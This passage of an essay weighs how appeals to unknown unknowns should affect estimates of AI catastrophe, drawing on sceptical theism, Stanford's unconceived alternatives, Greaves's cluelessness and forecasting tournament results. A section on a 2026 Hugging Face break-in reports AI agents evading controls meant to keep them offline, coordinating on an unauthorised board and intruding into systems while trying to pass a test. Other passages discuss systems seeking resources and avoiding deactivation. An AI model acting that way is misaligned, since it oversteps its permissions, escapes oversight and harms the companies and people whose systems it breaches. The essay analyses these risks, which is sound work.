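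Matthew Barnett, who gave Colbourn the most detailed account of how things might go well, has since made this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that the book isn't full of evidence, though its title leads one to expect that it would be. They are not neutral, since they published the essay on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, and they open it by saying that critics expect their work to destroy the world. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they were refusing to count any evidence that wasn't empirical.

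The claim in the book's title is technically falsifiable, because somebody could build a superintelligence and people could survive, but that would be a terrible way to find out. A claim that nobody can safely test may still be true, but if someone is nearly certain of it, we can ask what they expect to see before a superintelligence is built that their critics don't. We can ask the same of someone who is nearly certain that all will be well, because only a catastrophe could finally prove them wrong.

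### Sceptical theism

Philosophers of religion have debated an argument with the same structure for about forty years. In an example from William Rowe, a fawn burns to death in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only if some greater good required it. Rowe could find no such good, and inferred that there probably wasn't one. Sceptical theists reply that an all-knowing God would have reasons people couldn't guess, so their failure to see one is very little evidence that none exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* points out that an atheist can accept this reply too, because the reply is about what people can see.

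Stephen Wykstra gave the reply its modern form in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984). He proposed a condition for when failing to see something counts as evidence. In a simple version, you can reasonably draw a conclusion from what you see only if it's reasonable to believe that you would probably have seen something different if the conclusion were false. Suppose a doctor drops a needle, picks it up, looks at it and says it has no germs on it. This is unreasonable, because the needle would look the same with germs on it. He could reasonably say that the needle wasn't bent, though, because he would probably have seen a bend.

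Wykstra's condition concerns d, the detection chance from the calculation for failed searches. In the version he and Timothy Perrine later defended, d must be above 50%. *Foundations of skeptical theism* responds to a critic who said the condition would rule out ordinary inductive evidence. Wykstra and Perrine apply it only to evidence that is meant to take someone all the way from doubt to belief. A failed search with a lower d still provides weak evidence, as with the lost passport, but it is unlikely to take anyone that far.

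Sceptical theists argue that d is tiny for God's reasons, because people compared with God are like infants compared with their parents. Rowe answered that a loving parent who puts a child through painful surgery stays to comfort the child, but many people suffer without any sign of God. The sceptical theist can reply that God's silence may also serve a good that nobody knows of. Unknown goods would then explain away both the suffering and the silence, and critics ask whether there is any evidence they couldn't explain away.

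According to Jonback, Ian Wilks took this objection furthest. If God may have unknown reasons for anything, he may have had one for giving astronomers overwhelming evidence that the Sun does not go round the Earth, even if it does. Others make the same point about the age of the Earth, or about an afterlife that believers accept only because they think God revealed it. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, applies the objection to ethics. If any suffering may be necessary for some hidden good, it is hard to see why anyone should pull a drowning child out of a pond.

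Sceptical theists have several replies. On astronomy, they say people can learn about the world by looking at it, without first proving that God isn't deceiving them. This works less well for the afterlife, because nobody can observe it. On the drowning child, some say God's purpose may require only that people are free to let bad things happen, as a parent lets a child choose whether to do her homework, so saving the child would not spoil the purpose. Others accept that nobody can work out the total value of an act, but say this is true whether or not sceptical theism is right, because nobody knows all the consequences of what they do. They add that the goods and evils people know of may be a fair guide to what humans should do, even if they are a poor guide to what God should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they haven't developed this last idea at great length.

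Most of these replies try to explain why ignorance matters for God's purposes but not for everything else. Someone who says that an unknown safeguard will stop AI needs a similar explanation, but can't use the one sceptical theists give. They appeal to a mind far beyond ours, which would explain why people can't see its reasons, but no such mind is arranging unknown safeguards. The parallel works better for those who worry about AI, because people might not foresee a superintelligence's plans. But theists define God as all-powerful, while people disagree about how much power an AI would have.

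Michael Bergmann, who wrote one of the standard statements of sceptical theism, says we have no good reason to think that the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods, and he says the same about evils. Applied to AI, this would mean we can't assume that the known threats and safeguards are representative of the unknown ones. It gives us no reason to expect the unknown ones to be mostly safeguards or mostly threats.

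Perrine and Wykstra also explain why more of the same evidence can stop counting against a view after a while. Daily sunrises and sunsets rule out the idea that the Earth circles the Sun while always keeping the same face towards it. They don't count against the idea that the Earth also spins, however many of them people watch. Similarly, suppose that 4 points of Clara's 10% are for a catastrophe that would follow years of visible trouble and 6 are for one that would come without warning. Ten quiet years, in which AI becomes far more powerful, might rule out the first kind, and her estimate would fall to about 6% (6/96). Another ten might not change it, which would be legitimate. But if she had stayed at 10% by moving the 4 points to the catastrophe without warning, she would have been protecting her estimate from the evidence.

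The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a theory a "degenerating research program" if it survives only because its defenders keep adding to it. Some critics think sceptical theism is turning theism into one. To avoid this, theism's defenders have to show that the additions were to be expected all along. For AI, this is easier to check if people write down in advance what they would expect to see a few years before each kind of catastrophe.

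### Unconceived alternatives

An argument can appeal to things nobody has thought of without dismissing all evidence, as the philosopher Kyle Stanford has done with scientific theories. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every rival they can think of. *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (Konstantinou, 2022) quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem asking whether anyone could dare to claim that no other hypothesis is imaginable. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, ruling out rivals will leave scientists with a wrong one.

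Stanford uses the history of science to support the claim that there may be a theory nobody has thought of. Without such evidence, the claim would be as empty as the bridge owner's remark. He says the history contains abundant evidence that scientists repeatedly failed even to conceive of fundamentally different theories. Physicists in 1850, for example, accepted Newton's account of gravity without considering Einstein's, because nobody had thought of it yet. If this has happened with most fundamental theories so far, today's scientists should expect that they are failing to conceive of some theories too.

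Anjan Chakravartty called this argument a red herring in the debate over whether scientific theories are true. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, disagrees because he thinks unconceived alternatives help explain why science falls short, which a simple count of discarded theories would not do. But he also describes the record as mixed, so it supports a degree of doubt about some kinds of theory rather than about everything.

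The record also limits what follows from the doubt. It is mostly about deep theories that scientists support by eliminating rivals, so it has little bearing on a drug trial that assigned patients at random to deal with unknown factors. A deep theory can also turn out to be wrong without changing the answer to a practical question. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design safe bridges, although physicists have replaced it as a deep theory.

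Someone making Stanford's kind of argument about AI should therefore identify comparable past forecasts and show how often they missed something important, how often the omission changed the outcome, and in which direction. Stanford's own record can't supply the direction, because a theory that nobody has conceived of is neither good nor bad news in itself.

### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Some people argue for ignoring unknown unknowns because they could either raise or lower the estimate, and so cancel out. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the same idea as applied to the consequences of our actions, and finds that it is true only in some cases.

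Greaves's example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they then delay others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference means a different child, with a different life and different descendants. The unforeseen effects soon far outweigh the benefit to the old lady. Cowen argued in 2006 that such effects cancel out, at least for big decisions, but Greaves disagrees. If you toss a coin 100 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, you will end up about 8 steps from where you started, on average. After 10,000 tosses, you will be about 80 steps away. Some steps cancel, but the remainder grows with the number of tosses.

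The *expected* effects do cancel. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and every story about one has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. Greaves thinks it is reasonable to give both stories the same probability. Some unknowns about AI are like this. A researcher who misses a train might otherwise have discovered a vital safeguard or a dangerous shortcut, so the missed train is no reason to change an estimate of AI risk.

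The symmetry doesn't hold when the reasons on each side are of different kinds. Greaves gives the example of charities that hand out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, perhaps for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good, but they don't mirror each other, and it isn't clear how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness, and says that no plausible principle requires us to give each side 50% whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

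The unknowns that matter most for AI are of this complex kind. One reason to expect unlisted safeguards is that frightened people and companies with money at stake will look for them. One reason to expect unlisted threats is that a capable system with the wrong goals would look for gaps in its restrictions. These reasons are not symmetric, because the first depends on politics and markets and the second on what goals AI systems will have. Anyone who says they cancel should defend that claim about their relative strength.

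Even a factor that is equally likely to help or to hurt may change the estimate, depending on how its effect is measured. Suppose Clara reached 10% while ignoring such a factor. If it would add or subtract five percentage points, the average is still 10%. But if it would multiply or divide the odds by five, her estimate would become either 36% or 2%, which averages 19%. For someone who started at 90%, the same factor would bring the average down to 81%. Greaves describes the general difficulty that people can often measure the same quantity in several natural ways, and possibilities that seem balanced on one scale can seem unbalanced on another.

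She then explores the idea that a person facing complex cluelessness should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. She also allows that the sceptical answer may be right, and that people should settle on a figure as best they can. A range would at least show that Clara hasn't found a way to weigh the two sides. Clara shouldn't report 10% as though the two sides had balanced exactly.

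### Four questions to test the appeal

Once it is clear which argument someone is making, these questions help to establish whether it has any force.

1. Does the same premise support the opposite conclusion equally well? If "nobody knows what AI will do" is a reason to expect safety, it may be just as good a reason to expect disaster.
2. How large is the effect? The researcher with the drug trial could allow 4% for unnoticed flaws and see what happened to her confidence. A person who won't give even a rough size can't say whether 10% should become 9% or 1%.
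3. What would you have to see to change your mind, and by when? If the answer is "nothing", the argument would have been available whatever had happened, and it should not move the estimate.
4. Why does this apply to AI and not to medicine, bridges or your own predictions? A good answer names a difference, such as the lack of any way to run a trial.

Cowen argued in 2023 that extinction is a distant possibility because all specific futures are pretty unlikely. The same reasoning would make survival a distant possibility too, and Mowshowitz came close to saying so when he argued from the number of possible arrangements of matter.

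| Question | Extinction is distant (Cowen) | Survival is distant (mirror image) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite conclusion? | The same premise supports the mirror image | The same premise supports Cowen |
| How large? | "Distant", with no figure | Depends on how someone counts the futures |
| What would change it? | A more convincing case for the danger, he said two months later | A proven way to control AI, if its defender agrees to this beforehand |
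| Why AI? | Radical technological change is rare, and nobody foresaw the effects of printing | The same answer |

Extinction and survival can't both be distant possibilities, so at least one of these arguments must be bad. Since they share a premise and a form, both are bad. Cowen does best on the fourth question, because the arrival of a radically new technology is harder to predict than the result of a drug trial. But if that is a reason to distrust predictions of doom, it is also a reason to distrust his own prediction that AI will do considerably more good than harm.

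His later view that human bottlenecks will hold AI back does much better. The claim that people and institutions adopt technology slowly can't also be used to argue that AI will race ahead. He puts the extra growth at half a percentage point a year, so growth of 6% would count heavily against his view. The claim also applies to AI because AI has to work through offices, laboratories and governments to change the economy. Whether an AI that wanted power would have to wait for them is a further question, but people can investigate it.

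## Compare the estimate with how surprises have turned out

To make an argument like Stanford's about AI, we would need a record of what has surprised people and whether the surprises were good or bad. Anyone can start keeping one, and forecasters have been collecting some of the material for it since 2022.

### How to keep the record

For each event, write down the answers to four questions.

1. Did a published list name this kind of event beforehand? Note the list and its date, because people tend to remember having expected things that they didn't.
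2. What probability had people given it?
3. Was the surprise in kind, or only in timing or size? If everyone expects AI to do something in 2035 and it happens in 2025, the event was early, but it wasn't an unknown unknown.
4. Which way should it move the estimate, and by how much? This depends on the likelihood ratio.

Only events of an unexpected kind show what is missing from the lists. An expected development that arrives early may still be a good reason to change an estimate, but it is evidence about the speed of AI progress.

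### Two groups who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor cited, ran from June to October with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within two years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. The two groups often agreed about the next few years of AI, and months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

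Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for worrying. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second attempt in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every fortnight, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

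The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The forecasts defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. That definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live on under machines they can't control. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this focus because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The 20% may therefore be too low for this report's definition of catastrophe.

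The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that people would probably solve the problem of controlling AI. They also distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, that nobody knows how to align AI, and that competition makes companies careless. They thought that most capable systems would seek resources and avoid being switched off, whatever their final goals.

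Each side could summarise most of the other's case, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out Soares's argument that survival requires many things to go right. People who miss this argument are likely to see only the chain of steps that leads to catastrophe.

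The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected should therefore change the sceptics' views more.

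Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One of those three, who went from 21% to 18%, admitted leaving a safeguard, regulation, out of the original model.

### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change people's estimates most. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the most promising questions, and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they gave the probability of the event and the estimate they would hold if it happened. The researchers calculated the estimate they should hold if it didn't, using the rule that the two estimates, weighted by the probability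 of each outcome, must average to the present one.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Their estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Their estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
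| Experts agree on a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

(Every figure is a group median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and needn't average exactly.)

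Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost remove the concerned group's fears but wouldn't change the sceptics' estimate at all. A demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, though only to 1%. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, so most of the sceptics' expected changes had to be small.

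The question that would bring the groups closest together would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which could make a bigger difference.

The concerned group were also unsure which way some events would move them. In a ten-minute version of one question, their median estimate was 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and 23% if it didn't. In the hour-long version, it was 17% if this happened and again 23% if it didn't. The groups were small, so the difference could be chance. Some people, given more time, may also have thought such disasters would frighten governments into action. After such disasters, Clara could argue convincingly for either raising or lowering her estimate, so she should write down beforehand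 which she thinks would be right.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out the answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by September 2025. Forecasters had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it most. Three of the four AI questions concerned scores on standard tests. The fourth concerned when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025, while the median expert had expected it in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

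| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The same improvement in language models lies behind all four surprises, so it is safer to treat them as a single surprise with a ratio of about 3. If they were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The forecasters had also stopped updating their answers at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

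Someone who forecasts progress accurately may still be wrong about danger. Across the 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Clara therefore can't use these results to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. But the results weaken one of the sceptics' reasons for optimism, that dangerous AI would probably arrive too late to cause extinction by 2100.

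Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured a small fraction of what either group had predicted. These two technologies are weak evidence that software tends to arrive earlier than expected and heavy industry later. If that pattern held, it would be mildly reassuring about routes that require an AI to build factories.

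Later forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results for 2025 with a survey of predictions. The median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but AI scored 20 percentage points higher than they expected on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

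Two surveys of another Forecasting Research Institute panel suggest that experts' expectations still lag behind AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comments that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

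The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a contest called ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that the best AI systems could probably now forecast as well as superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 2026). *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes part of this. On some questions, the contest gives each forecaster the current price from a prediction market. None of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price by August, so a system could do well by staying close to it.

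The 2023 study included a question about AI's forecasting skill. The sceptics gave a 19% chance that the answer would be yes by 2030, and said a yes would double their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even if the answer is now yes, their estimate would still be very small.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest alarming entry for 2026 is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

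Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. METR found that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

The break-in was a kind of event that researchers had already considered, except possibly for one detail. The 2023 study had questions about cyberattacks, AI systems seeking power, and systems that copy themselves and avoid deactivation. The 2023 overview of catastrophic risks had a whole category for AI that goes rogue. But none of the study's question titles mentions large numbers of agents organising themselves, and someone who had thought only about a single rogue system could fairly record that detail as new.

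It also doesn't settle the study's main question about dangerous abilities, which requires a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources *and* avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Another reader of the institute's summary pointed out that avoiding deactivation could mean paying several cloud companies to run spare copies, or could mean hiding inside secured private computers, which is much harder. If the wording is loose, each side may later claim that the result supports its view.

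The agents in the break-in apparently didn't set out to do harm. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for ways to pass a test, and quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This counts against the idea that current systems are secretly hostile, but the concerned group's argument never required hostility. They expected a system pursuing an ordinary goal to treat restrictions as obstacles, as these agents did.

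OpenAI's own performance is less reassuring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed in the weeks before the attack. The behaviour had emerged by May, and OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much about alignment as security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). The company says it has since taken measures to stop agents from carrying out similar attacks on their own. If optimism depends on developers noticing trouble early, the two months OpenAI missed matter more than the measures it took afterwards.

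Suppose Clara thinks an event like this was 50% likely by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and 25% likely if it isn't. The event then doubles her odds of catastrophe, which raises her probability from 10% to 18%. A sceptic who used the same figures would go from 0.1% to 0.2%. If Clara had thought the event 45% likely without a catastrophe ahead, she would go only from 10% to 11%. Her choice between 25% and 45% is a judgement about AI, and she should make it without regard to which answer she would prefer.

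### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The best reassuring entry concerns one of the most familiar routes, AI helping an amateur make a biological weapon. In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts had not expected AI to match a team of specialists on a virology test until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. The timing was an alarming surprise, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

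Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI models help people with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

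A result like this is roughly 40% as likely if AI doubles a novice's chance of finishing as if AI makes no difference. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should now give doubling a probability of about 29%. Too few people finished in either group to rule out doubling.

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. On growing cells, they succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.6. So the evidence is against a dramatic effect but compatible with a modest one.

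The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. It didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from the same help, and it has no bearing on AI that escapes human control. Clara's estimate included 2% for an engineered pathogen. If half of that came from amateurs using AI, and she cut that half by a third because of the trial, her total would fall by about a third of a percentage point.

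### Reading the tally

| Event | On a list beforehand? | What was surprising | Which way it moves the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches specialists on a virology test, early 2025 | Yes | Timing | Up, for misuse |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | Yes | Timing | Up slightly, for people who expected slow progress |
| Mathematics and AI research tests, 2025 | Yes | Nothing | No change |
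| Hacking test, 2025 | Yes | Size | Up slightly |
| Laboratory trial, February 2026 | Yes | Size | Down slightly, for misuse by amateurs |
| AI draws level with superforecasters, July 2026 (disputed) | Yes | Timing | Up slightly |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, except perhaps the coordination | Mostly timing | Up |

Five entries are alarming and one is reassuring, but at least three of the alarming ones reflect the same discovery, that AI was improving faster than people had predicted. Anyone who already raised their estimate of the danger for that reason after the virology test should give the mathematics and forecasting entries less than full weight.

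Almost everything in the table was on at least one list. The record doesn't show a run of unlisted safeguards, which would have supported argument (b), or a run of unlisted threats. If Clara counts the coordination among the agents as one bad surprise in kind and the political reaction to GPT-4 as one good one, the textbook rule for short records gives a 50% chance that the next will be good, which is what she would have said with no record at all.

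With a longer record, the same rule could support the appeal. If ten of twelve surprises in kind had been reassuring, the rule would give an 11/14, or 79%, chance that the next one would be too. Clara would then have some reason to set her fallback estimate below her current one. She would still need to weigh the surprises by size, because ten small pieces of good news may not make up for one very bad surprise.

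### How the tally can mislead

Journalists report a break-in more readily than a quiet year, so alarming surprises are easier to find. Suppose there have been 50 alarming surprises and 50 reassuring ones, and the news covers 80% of the alarming ones and 20% of the reassuring ones. A reader who counted every reported surprise would find 40 alarming and 10 reassuring, and would wrongly conclude that four in five surprises are bad. She could correct this by dividing each count by the fraction of such surprises that the news covers, but nobody knows those fractions.

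Some alarming events go unreported too. OpenAI's agents misbehaved for about two months before the public heard of it, and a company that catches a problem early may never mention it. Nobody knows for certain whether press attention or company secrecy distorts the record more.

One way to avoid both problems is to choose the events before anyone knows how they will turn out. The tournament's organisers wrote their questions in 2022 and have to report every answer, including the dull ones. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. But nobody can write a question about something they haven't thought of. A fixed list of questions gives a fair sample of surprises in timing and size, while surprises in kind appear only in an open record, which is subject to both problems. Clara should therefore keep the list and the open record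 separate.

Small events may also be a poor guide to catastrophe. As with the Good-Turing estimate, a record can show how often something new happens but not how bad the worst of it could be. An account of how AI could cause a catastrophe can connect the two. If Clara believes that a catastrophe would grow out of ordinary failures of control, she can learn something about it from each failure. If she believes it would come suddenly from a system much more capable than today's, she might learn very little from even a hundred minor incidents.

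The table will also never include human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Survivors of a loss of control could in principle record it, if they recognised what had happened.

The tournament's next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. Clara can write down her own probabilities for questions like this now, and how much each answer would change her estimate of the danger.
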